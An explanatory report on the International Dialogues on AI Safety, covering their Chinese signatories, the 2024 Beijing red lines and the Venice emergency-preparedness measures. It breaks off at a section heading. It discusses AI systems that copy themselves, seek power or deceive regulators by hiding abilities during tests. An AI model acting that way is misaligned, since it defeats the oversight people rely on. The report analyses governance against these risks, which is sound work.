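# Chinese scientists and the call for international AI emergency preparedness: the International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023 to 2026

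## The dialogues, their organisers and the Chinese signatories

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of closed meetings at which senior computer scientists and governance experts from China, North America, Europe and Singapore discuss how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and what governments should do about it. The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and the fifth in April 2026. Every meeting has produced a joint statement. Together, the statements call for governments to agree on things that no AI system may do and to prepare for AI emergencies, and for developers to prove the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

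Few open letters about AI risk have as many Chinese signatories as the IDAIS statements. These signatories include a former vice foreign minister, a counsellor to China's cabinet and two staff members of a research institute under the industry ministry. The main question about the series is whether their signatures have affected Chinese policy. The answer depends partly on what such meetings can achieve, and on how close the signatories are to the state.

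### What an unofficial dialogue can and cannot do

IDAIS is a Track II dialogue, in which experts from different countries meet without a mandate to negotiate for their governments. The participants are typically professors, think-tank researchers, executives and retired officials. Track I is ordinary diplomacy, in which ministers or civil servants meet under instructions and can sign commitments that bind the state. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials, usually speaking for themselves, meet with outside experts so that a government can hear and suggest ideas without committing itself.

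A US-Chinese dialogue series on the digital economy has the usual Track II form. Its eighth round, held in Beijing in October 2025, brought together former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry for off-the-record talks, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Despite its title, the agreement records only the consensus of the participants and binds neither government.

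The same holds for IDAIS. No signatory can promise that China will report an AI accident to other states, or that the United States will delay the release of a model. Participants can, however, work out a proposal in enough detail for officials to use, and find out in advance which parts the other side would reject. Governments tolerate such talks because officials can borrow useful ideas without crediting anyone and ignore the rest. This also makes influence hard to trace. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a participant with good official connections is bringing new ideas home or repeating abroad what the government already thinks.

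In practice the boundary between the tracks is a little blurred. Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive at Singapore's media and technology regulator, signed the Venice statement, and Karine Perset, who headed the AI division of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, signed the first statement. Both signed as individuals, though.

### How a meeting runs

Four people convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin, also of Tsinghua. FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research group, wrote in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that the conveners wanted a shared understanding of the risks and a way to inform talks between governments. The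 meeting was well timed to inform such talks, since the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park followed directly.

The format has changed little since. An invited group meets in private for two to four days. On the first day in Beijing, participants compared AI safety research agendas and possible systems of regulation. The Venice sessions covered early-warning thresholds (capability levels at which a model may be close to something forbidden and needs stricter checks), national AI safety institutes, international governance, and verification (ways for one party to check another's claims about its AI systems without having to trust it). The group then writes a consensus statement based on the discussion, which participants sign individually. The organisers' site, International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate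 extreme risks*, lists most signatories' posts beside their names, but no university, company or ministry signs as a body.

The last step is to present the text to people with power. In Venice, drafting took up the first half of the event, and policy experts, including former heads of state, came for the second half to hear the result, as FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined on the second day and is listed as a signatory, so signatories did not necessarily help draft the text.

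In Beijing, the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second day. The International Dialogues on AI Safety organisers write that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about it, but they are describing a private conversation and name no official. Polite interest from an official who has just received a delegation of famous scientists is weak evidence of support. In Shanghai, the scientists again met senior Chinese officials and technology executives after their discussions.

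The Shanghai meeting ran from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a yearly event in the city with central government backing. On 24 July Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, received the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and other leading experts. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) describes them as guests of the conference. Hinton also discussed AI safety in private meetings during his visit, according to the *Special Edition* on the conference by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation whose founder signed the Shanghai statement. Foreign scientists had access to senior people that week, but it is unclear how much of that access was due to IDAIS, to the conference or to Hinton's fame.

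### Organisers, local partners and money

FAR.AI organised the first meeting with Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, which runs Ditchley Park. The Safe AI Forum, which now convenes the series, started in 2023 as a project under FAR.AI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an established charity lets a new one operate under its legal and financial standing. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced that the Forum had become an independent non-profit. According to Safe AI Forum's *Our mission*, it is a US charity that aims to foster international collaboration to reduce AI risks.

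Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the Safe AI Forum. Heide, who leads it, previously researched Chinese AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Chinese data and technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies and two consultancies, according to FAR.AI's profile, *Fynn Heide*. The Forum's staff also do research. On MATS's *Safe AI Forum* page, the Forum offers applicants to a research training programme work on standards for reporting AI incidents, joint investigations and protocols for managing a crisis. The organisers therefore have views on emergency preparedness, and they sign the statements too. Four people on the Venice list worked for the Forum, and a fifth, Adam Gleave, runs FAR.AI.

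Local partners have varied. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, collaborated on the Venice meeting. In Shanghai the partners were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, of which Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research centre that builds its own large models. Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the London meeting. Contact continues between meetings. In March 2026, a month before London, Heide took a delegation to Yao's College of Artificial Intelligence at Tsinghua, according to the university's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

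The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* entry lists two grants for the dialogues, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. According to FAR.AI's page on the series, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the Forum takes no funding from corporate AI labs. That rule removes one obvious conflict of interest, though it covers only the Forum's own income. This information doesn't show what the local partners contributed in Shanghai or who paid for the 2023 and 2024 meetings.

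| Meeting | Organisers and partners | Theme of the statement | Signatories from mainland Chinese institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | FAR.AI, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | Coordinated action on safety research and governance | 4 |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum | Red lines for AI development | 13 |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good; emergency preparedness | 11, or 12 with Zhang Ya-Qin |
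| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI deception and human control | 15 |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | At least 2 (Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin) |

The figures in the last column count the Chinese signatories on the organisers' lists, based on the employer given beside each name. They include Fu Ying, who is listed without a post, and leave out Chinese researchers at foreign universities. The whole list had 19 names in 2023 and 32 in Shanghai. The London dates come from a bilingual notice by Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The London figure is a minimum because it covers only the two Chinese signatories whom Tsinghua University names in its report of the meeting.

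Several terms recur in the statements. A red line is a behaviour or capability that no AI system should be allowed to have, whatever its benefits, such as copying itself without human approval. A tripwire is an agreed sign, such as a particular result in a safety test, that triggers a set response. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system. In the Venice text, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reprints, the signatories want frontier developers to demonstrate to their own national authorities that a system will not cross the red lines.

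### The Chinese signatories

Twenty-five people from mainland China signed at least one of the first four statements. Fourteen signed only one, while six signed three or more: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang.

Andrew Yao has signed the most statements, all five. He is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and of its College of Artificial Intelligence, in addition to his post in Shanghai. His authority is primarily scientific, but he also leads several state-funded institutions, including those where younger signatories such as He Tianxing and Xu Wei work.

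Zhang Ya-Qin was president of the technology company Baidu before he founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, and he is a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He signed the statements from the dialogues near Oxford and in Beijing, Shanghai and London. He also took part in the Venice dialogue, but it is uncertain whether he signed there. FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* page lists him as a signatory, but the organisers' Venice list omits him. The two records also conflict over the Berkeley professor Dawn Song, who is a Venice signatory only on FAR.AI's page, so one of them is wrong. Nothing suggests that Zhang had come to doubt the dialogues. In FAR.AI's report on Venice, he praised the series and claimed that governments, "including China", had drawn on its statements when making policy. That claim needs independent evidence because he is a founder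 of the dialogues.

Xue Lan has the clearest formal tie to the government. He holds an advisory post as a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, and chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Who they are* (2025). At Tsinghua, he is dean of Schwarzman College and heads the Institute for AI International Governance. He is a public policy scholar, not a computer scientist. He signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

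Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed the same three statements as Xue. She is the only career diplomat among the main Chinese signatories. Retired officials of her rank are typical participants in Track II talks because they know how ministry officials think and whom to call, and the government can still say that they speak only for themselves.

Zeng Yi directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation, and was a member of the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Zhang Hongjiang is the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, and a foreign member of the US National Academy of Engineering. Both signed the statements from the dialogues near Oxford, in Beijing and in Venice. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's chairman and a professor at Peking University, signed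 only the Beijing statement.

Wei Kai and Hu Naying first appear as signatories in Shanghai. Both work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, where Wei directs the institute for AI. Each also chairs a group in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body of Chinese companies and institutes; Hu's deals with security and governance. Their addition may be the most significant change in the Chinese list since 2023. CAICT routinely advises the government and drafts technical standards, so the two are closer to rule-making than a well-known professor would be, although they are not ministry officials and could not commit the ministry.

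Zeng, Zhang Hongjiang, Huang, BAAI director Wang Zhongyuan and Peking University alignment researcher Yang Yaodong had signed earlier statements but are absent from the Shanghai list. BAAI had three names on the Beijing statement, two on the Venice one and none on the Shanghai one. The change of host city seems a more likely explanation than a retreat from the subject. Five of the eight new Chinese signatories in Shanghai came from the city's own institutes, universities and companies.

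The absentees' activities elsewhere are also evidence against a retreat. Zeng signed a March 2026 declaration on AI from The Elders, a group of former statesmen and stateswomen, under a new title, founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. BAAI belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other states. Leading Chinese institutions launched the association around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Qi Zhi and CAICT among the other members. So many of the Chinese IDAIS signatories work for institutions that now represent China on AI safety abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the association to years of positioning by well-connected Chinese experts, and to concerns that a small group of scientists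 held in the late 2010s, well before the first IDAIS meeting.

Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped to host the Shanghai meeting, and the organisers name him among the prominent participants. He is not on the list of signatories, although two of his researchers, Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie, are. The list does not show why. As head of a government-backed laboratory, he may have preferred not to sign a text that asks for binding limits on laboratories like his own, or he may have opened the event and left. But in 2026 he became chair of an official working group, with Wei Kai as one of the vice-chairs, and used its first meeting to call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

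### Other unofficial channels

IDAIS is one of several such channels. In 2024 Concordia AI counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI with Chinese participants since 2022, of which only two dealt with the safety of frontier systems. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which Fu Ying founded, holds talks with the Brookings Institution in Washington, and the non-profit INHR and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) run a trilateral dialogue that includes Chinese experts. Both are mainly about military and security uses of AI, where the emergency is a clash between armed forces. It is not clear that either has proposed anything like the registration duties and tripwires of the Venice statement. Some IDAIS participants also make their case in public. On 30 April 2026, less than two weeks after the London meeting, Xue Lan spoke about existential risks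 from AI at an open meeting on Capitol Hill that Senator Bernie Sanders had convened. The other speakers included Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who signed the first and fourth IDAIS statements. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), a report by Xue's institute, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, describes a general appeal for stronger international cooperation.

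## October 2023 to March 2024: the first statement and the Beijing red lines

### The Ditchley statement

On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley Park summit opened, the organisers of the first dialogue released its statement in English and Chinese. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's centre at Berkeley, includes both versions. The signatories believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. They wrote that users could already easily bypass developers' safety filters, and that the best systems might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also warned that later systems might escape human control, and that even systems that did what their designers wanted could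 weaken or displace existing institutions.

The Chinese version is, if anything, stronger. It uses "will pose" where the English uses "may pose". It also requires developers to obtain the regulator's approval by proving that their systems will not cross red lines, whereas in the English version they "should" show this "to regulators' satisfaction". These differences may be accidents of translation, but they are evidence against the idea that the Chinese signatories accepted a weaker text for readers at home. The conveners' remarks in the press release differ more than the two versions do. Zhang Ya-Qin asked governments and companies to invest heavily in safety research, and Yao asked the world to work together. Russell said that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems".

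The signatories wanted an "international coordination process for advanced AI", but did not say who would run it or whether its decisions would be binding. They were more specific about domestic regulation. They wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and adapted versions. Governments should also monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and make developers submit to independent audits. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy, but the statement did not name any red lines. Although a company can shut down a model on its own servers, nobody can recall the copies once thousands of people have downloaded them.

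At Bletchley, 28 countries including China made broad commitments to work together on the risks of advanced AI, according to the Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks*. The scientists' statement came out one day earlier, probably too late to change what governments had negotiated. Some of its content may have reached the British hosts sooner, because the scientists had met earlier in October and one signatory, Sana Khareghani, was a former head of the UK Government Office for Artificial Intelligence.

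### The five red lines

The second meeting, which BAAI co-hosted in Beijing in March 2024, produced the missing list. Just over half of the signatories worked at mainland Chinese institutions. Concordia AI notes in issue 13 of its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the statement's Chinese title translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus" and does not mention red lines. The conditions below come from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

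| Red line | Condition | Terms without a definition |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | No system may "be able to copy or improve itself" unless it has "explicit human approval and assistance"; the ban covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater abilities | "approval", "assistance" |
| Power seeking | No system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | "unduly" |
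| Assisting weapon development | No system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or to violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | "substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | No system may have the ability to "autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | "serious", "equivalent" |
| Deception | No system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines | "consistently" |

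The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit an ability, whether or not the system ever uses it. The line on power seeking prohibits actions, and the line on weapons prohibits an effect on what people can do. A developer can test for an ability before release, at least in principle, but actions may only show up after months of use. It is unclear whether a model counts as "able" to carry out a cyberattack if it has the skill but its developer has trained it to refuse.

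The deception line is narrower than its title. It covers a system that misleads the people responsible for checking it, about either what it can do or what it is likely to do, but not a chatbot that lies to a customer or bluffs at poker. The other four lines depend on this one because regulators would enforce them largely through tests. If a system could recognise a test and hide its ability to copy itself, regulators would learn nothing from a clean result. The same would be true for weapons, cyberattacks and power seeking. The deception line is also the hardest to check, since a system that successfully deceives its examiners will look harmless to them. Regulators would need evidence that does not depend on how the system behaves under examination, such as records of what it did in real use.

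### How the lines would be enforced

The Beijing signatories asked governments to immediately introduce domestic registration for models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. A developer can estimate compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, before training starts, but can measure capability only once the model exists. A compute threshold would therefore let a government learn about a powerful system before it was built. The Ditchley statement had only a capability threshold, and neither text gives a figure. Registration would show governments which advanced systems were within their borders and give them ways to stop a dangerous model from spreading or running. The Beijing text does not repeat the Ditchley demand for the immediate shutdown of every copy.

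Chinese legal scholars were already working on registration. On 16 March 2024, five days after the meeting ended, a group under Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law published a draft national AI law. It would require developers to register "critical AI systems" and test them every year, according to AI Safety in China. The draft has 96 articles, so it can hardly have been a response to the Beijing statement. The two groups more likely reached the idea independently. The draft also exempts free open-source models, which the Ditchley signatories had wanted to include.

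The main penalty in the Beijing plan is loss of trade. Regulators in each country would adopt similar rules against crossing the red lines. An international audit would then determine whether a country's regulations, rather than its companies' models, met the common standard, and the country's access to global markets would depend on the result. The signatories thought this would effectively prevent the development and deployment of dangerous systems. That seems too optimistic, because a developer that uses a model only in its own laboratory, or builds it for the armed forces, would lose no sales if global markets were closed to it. The text also leaves open who would conduct the audit, what a failing country could no longer sell, and who would impose the penalty on the United States or China.

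Developers would bear the burden of demonstrating convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, for example through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A proof is a much stricter standard than testing, because it would show that a system cannot misbehave under stated assumptions, whereas testing can show only that evaluators failed to make it misbehave. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, considers whether developers of current large language models could meet such a burden and concludes that "probably they cannot". Its reasons are that nobody can trace in detail why these models produce a given output, and that users keep finding prompts that defeat the safeguards. Governments that applied the strict version of the rule would have to stop much of the industry. Russell's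 remark at Ditchley suggests that he would accept this, but it is less clear that every signatory would. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, both signed in Beijing, but, as Concordia AI noted, the statement did not commit their companies to any concrete measure.

Both statements also ask developers and governments to devote at least one third of their AI research and development budgets to safety. Some signatories publicly proposed less. Later in March 2024, Zhang Hongjiang, who had signed both texts, called for at least 10 or 15 per cent. He drew a comparison with makers of nuclear plant equipment, who he said spend 95 per cent of their R&D costs on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin also publicly proposed less than one third, according to AI Safety in China.

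Chinese public funding was even further from one third. On 15 March the National Natural Science Foundation of China announced 31 grants for new AI methods, worth 38 million yuan (a little over $5 million), and safety was only one of several topics. Its section on "safety or security problems" dealt mainly with problems such as poisoned training data and hidden backdoors, not with keeping AI systems under human control. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a funder could count security research toward the one third and reach it without funding any research on the risks that worried the signatories most.

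### Which lines a regulator could test

A year later, Russell and eight other members of a World Economic Forum council wrote in the Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) that a good red line prohibits something well defined and measurable, obviously unacceptable, and unacceptable everywhere. The Beijing lines vary a good deal in how well defined and measurable their prohibitions are.

Copying is the easiest to measure. Evaluators can give a system access to a computer and see whether a working copy of it appears elsewhere. *AI crosses 'red line' after learning to replicate itself* (Cuthbertson, 2025) reported that a team at Fudan University had claimed such a result by January 2025. Evaluators can also test cyberattacks in a simulated network, where it is fairly clear that "autonomously" means without human help. They would have to estimate the harm because a simulation causes no financial losses,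 but governments could define "serious" losses by naming a sum.

Applying the red line on weapons requires comparing what people can do with an AI system and without it. A biologist and a school leaver will gain different amounts from the same answer. Russell and his co-authors concede that such a line is hard to define clearly, because effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. An experiment can measure how much a system helps a particular group, but how much help counts as "substantial" is a political decision that the statement leaves to others.

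"Unduly" is worse, because nobody can measure an undue gain in power without first deciding how much power an AI system should have. The OECD essay gives a persuasive answer and a request for more computing power to finish a harmless task as unclear cases. Its suggested replacement is an action that leaves the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This is an improvement, since evaluators could at least list a system's resources before and after an action. But it uses "substantially" again, and it might cover a system that installs a useful program at its user's request.

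### AI systems that write their developers' code

Leading developers now have AI systems write much of their code, including code for building the next systems, under staff supervision. The Beijing red line on self-improvement covers this practice because its definition includes creating new systems of similar or greater abilities. It is not yet clear whether staff supervision amounts to the "explicit human approval and assistance" that the red line requires.

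On an ordinary reading, they do, because employees choose the goals, assign the tasks, review the changes and decide when to start a training run. The text requires both approval and assistance but sets no minimum for either, so the human share of the work could shrink almost to nothing without breaking the rule as written. An engineer who accepts hundreds of AI-written changes without understanding them has still explicitly approved them, and a researcher who only supplies the computing power has still assisted.

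The words "be able to" support a stricter reading. A system that could do the whole job alone arguably crosses the line even if its developer chooses to supervise it, unless controls stop it from starting a training run by itself.

Several Safe AI Forum staff members and researchers from Fudan, Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Western organisations tried to make the rule more precise in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025). They acknowledged that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". After a two-day workshop with 20 participants, they proposed that AI agents count as automating most of a company's research and engineering when the company would lose more productivity by giving them up than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. They argued that by the time a company reaches that point, it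 should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its systems and be able to detect an agent that starts an unauthorised training run.

This seems a better standard than a signature on a code change, because it concerns what the person approving the change knows. But the thresholds are meant as communication tools, not triggers for action, so crossing one would not oblige a company to stop.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) takes a stricter position, arguing that developers should honour the Beijing line and require human oversight until there is a strong safety case for doing without it. It also argues that review by another AI system is no substitute for human understanding. The paper discusses audits that question staff to test whether they understand the work, and admits that staff might cram beforehand or get the answers from an AI tool.

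On this reading, supervised code-writing stays within the red line only if the supervisors understand what they approve. Outsiders have had few ways to check whether they do. In April 2025, Clymer and colleagues wrote that the American and British government institutes that test AI models had no mechanism for assessing systems that companies used only internally.

### The charge of vagueness

The obvious weakness of the Beijing list is that its terms are undefined, and AI researchers disagree about whether better definitions would help. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants were divided on red lines for autonomous AI research, and even supporters saw difficulties. For example, "self-improvement" could include a routine optimisation that makes software run faster. One participant argued that the more concrete a red line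 becomes, the less it has to do with the abstract risk behind it. This objection is more serious because greater precision wouldn't resolve it. A regulator could quite easily check a ban on unauthorised training runs, for instance, but the ban wouldn't prevent a dangerous jump in ability during an authorised run.

Zeng Yi, who signed the Beijing statement, has also criticised it. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues call the five lines "somewhat ad hoc" and say they lack a theoretical framework, though they accept them as an initial step. Their own scheme traces the stages by which an AI failure would become a catastrophe and places a barrier at each. This produces four prohibitions: AI must not bypass human oversight, help anyone to act against masses of people without their consent, change the operating rules of infrastructure without authorisation,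 or independently research technologies that do not benefit humanity.

The oversight rule includes a ban on deception, which the authors treat as the foundation for enforcing the rest. This supports the special role that deception has in the Beijing list. The scheme also covers mass surveillance and manipulation, which the Beijing signatories left out. But it is no easier to test than the Beijing list, and the authors acknowledge that "critical decisions" and "non-beneficial" technologies still need definitions.

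Defenders of the Beijing list can note that its signatories called it "non-exhaustive", promised to build on it at later meetings, and asked for ways to put the red lines into practice before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them. The signatories took up enforcement at the next meeting, in Venice, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*.

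The OECD essay describes how vague red lines could become testable. Experts first agree on clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then work through the grey area between them until little ambiguity is left. Courts have long done something similar with words like "undue", but they can settle disputed cases, and no body has the authority to rule on whether an AI system's gain in power was undue.

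The defence was good in March 2024 but has weakened since. Later work has produced longer lists of red lines more readily than agreed tests. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) sorts possible red lines into seven areas, from manipulation to human rights, and notes that the specific lines do not represent full consensus among the participants. Legislators have mostly taken a different approach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of places outside the top rank of AI powers, found that prohibitions mostly concern how people use general-purpose AI, not what it can do, and that about half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law. Bans on uses are easier to write because they regulate people, but they would not stop a system that copied itself without anyone's instruction.

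### The meeting with officials

Nearly everything known about the scientists' meeting with senior Chinese officials and chief executives on 11 March 2024 comes from the organisers. FAR.AI's press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), names one guest, Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, who did not sign the statement. The version on FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* page omits his name. Both accounts mention a discussion of existential risk and the need for international cooperation, but neither gives the officials' ministries or any objections or promises they made.

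The organisers report enthusiasm for the statement as a whole, so it is unclear which parts appealed to officials. An official could have been thinking of the line on weapons of mass destruction, which hardly any government would oppose, or of an international audit of China's regulations, which it would be remarkable for a Chinese official to welcome.

The Financial Times took the presence of officials as a signal of "tacit official endorsement for the forum and its outcomes". Endorsement of the forum is a reasonable inference, because foreign scientists could hardly have met senior officials in Beijing against the government's wishes. The inference is much weaker for the outcomes, since officials can listen to a proposal without accepting it. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) quoted Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who signed the statement, as describing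 "remarkable agreement" on the red lines, but he was referring to agreement among participants the organisers had invited.

Xue Lan's public remarks are better evidence of how the idea might spread. In an interview with the state-run magazine *China Newsweek* on 19 March, he said that countries had obvious common interests, such as preventing a loss of control over AI. He suggested that they could therefore agree on global rules for these "bottom lines", as they have for aviation safety, and leave the risks of everyday use to national governments. Concordia AI thought this might mean China's diplomatic establishment was open to such ideas.

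## September 2024: the Venice proposal for emergency preparedness

The Beijing signatories had listed red lines, things that no AI system may do. Six months later in Venice, the group considered what governments would need to have ready if a system crossed one or came close. It proposed emergency preparedness, meaning arrangements that states make in advance for handling a severe AI incident. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also calls on developers to prove that their systems are safe and on governments to fund research on verification. Preparedness comes first in the text, and governments could probably begin on it soonest, since much of it needs no new science.

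"Public good" in the title is a term from economics. It means something that benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to pay for it, so each party is tempted to let others pay. If an AI catastrophe in one country could harm all the others, each country benefits from the others' precautions but may spend too little on its own. The usual remedy is an agreement on minimum precautions.

### National authorities and an international body

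Under the proposal, each state would develop authorities able to "detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks" within its jurisdiction. These authorities would then draw up a global contingency plan together. An international body would convene them and make sure every state adopts a minimum set of measures.

The signatories describe this body as an initial mechanism. In the longer term they want an international regime that prevents the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe. That is a far bigger request, because the regime would need the power to stop development, while a body that coordinates emergency plans can be useful without it.

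The national level matters most at the start, because an international body can pass on only what its members know. Several governments already had AI safety institutes in September 2024, and the signatories asked states to fund them properly. But these institutes have no enforcement powers, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a closed session of 36 experts in London in December 2025. Companies voluntarily let the institutes test new models, and might stop if the institutes could also punish them. So the public bodies that understand frontier AI best cannot give companies orders, and the regulators with that power lack the expertise to use it well. The Venice text does not specify whether a state should give its institute new powers, create a separate regulator or connect the two.

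The international body's powers are also unsettled. It would foster collaboration on the "development and auditing" of safety regulations in different jurisdictions, but the version that Noema reprinted has "development and eventual auditing". Officials in Beijing or Washington would care about the extra word because it affects whether outsiders could inspect their rules from the start or only later. With either wording, the Chinese signatories, among them Xue Lan and Fu Ying, accepted in principle that an international process might audit Chinese regulation, as the Beijing signatories had.

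### The five measures

The statement lists five measures: model registration, disclosure, incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans. It describes each in only a few words, so any account of how they would work has to add some steps that it leaves out.

Developers would presumably register their models with the national authority. The Venice text does not specify which models, or what a registration would contain, although the Beijing statement had called for thresholds of compute or capability. Registration alone would not restrict developers. Its main benefit would be helping the authority identify the system responsible after something had gone wrong. The Future Society reports that investigators frequently cannot tell which AI system was involved in an incident, how someone had modified it or where else it might be running. A register would help with all of this only if it included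 modified copies and systems that companies use internally.

The signatories mention disclosure alongside registration but don't define the term. It most likely means that developers would routinely give the authority information about registered models, such as the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, before any incident. The authority could use this information to decide which models to watch and which emergencies to plan for. It might not share the information abroad, because a rival could also learn from high scores on hacking tests how strong a model is.

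After an incident, the developer or an organisation that uses the system tells the national authority what happened, and the authority warns other states if the danger could reach them. The warning gives the recipients time to disconnect the same model, fix the same weakness in their own computers or look for damage they have not noticed. This works only if the recipients have the skill to understand the report and the legal power to act on it. Otherwise, as The Future Society puts it, reporting requirements "document incidents faster without preventing them".

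A tripwire fixes the response in advance, so that the decision to stop isn't made under pressure from a product launch or a rival's progress. Suppose evaluators find that a model can copy itself to outside servers without help. An agreed tripwire might then require the developer to halt training, secure the model and inform the national authority within a set time. The authority would tell its foreign counterparts, and training would resume only after agreed checks. The statement gives no such example. The closest it comes is a separate proposal on proof of safety, which would let states require independent experts to approve a developer's safety case once a model exceeds an early-warning threshold.

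The Future Society compares such triggers to the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices move too sharply. An exchange can stop trading because the trades pass through its own systems, but no public body has that kind of control over frontier AI. An AI tripwire would therefore depend on the developer to run the test, report the result honestly and stop.

Contingency plans set out who may order a shutdown after an alarm, who contacts whom, which services to disconnect and how to restore them. A national plan can deal with companies and infrastructure at home. States would need the global plan when a model from one country runs on servers in a second and does harm in a third. The Future Society found that many organisations had response plans they had never tested, while the aviation and nuclear industries must hold regular exercises. Somewhat surprisingly, the Venice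 signatories did not ask for joint exercises, which would be fairly cheap and need not reveal anything about a country's best models.

Under the proposal, the international body "would ensure" that states adopt registration, disclosure and tripwires, but "experts and safety authorities" should establish incident reporting and contingency plans. This division may just be loose drafting, since an earlier paragraph lists all five measures as commitments of the national authorities. If the signatories intended it, the body would have no duty to ensure that states report incidents to each other.

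### Market access and the separation from rivalry

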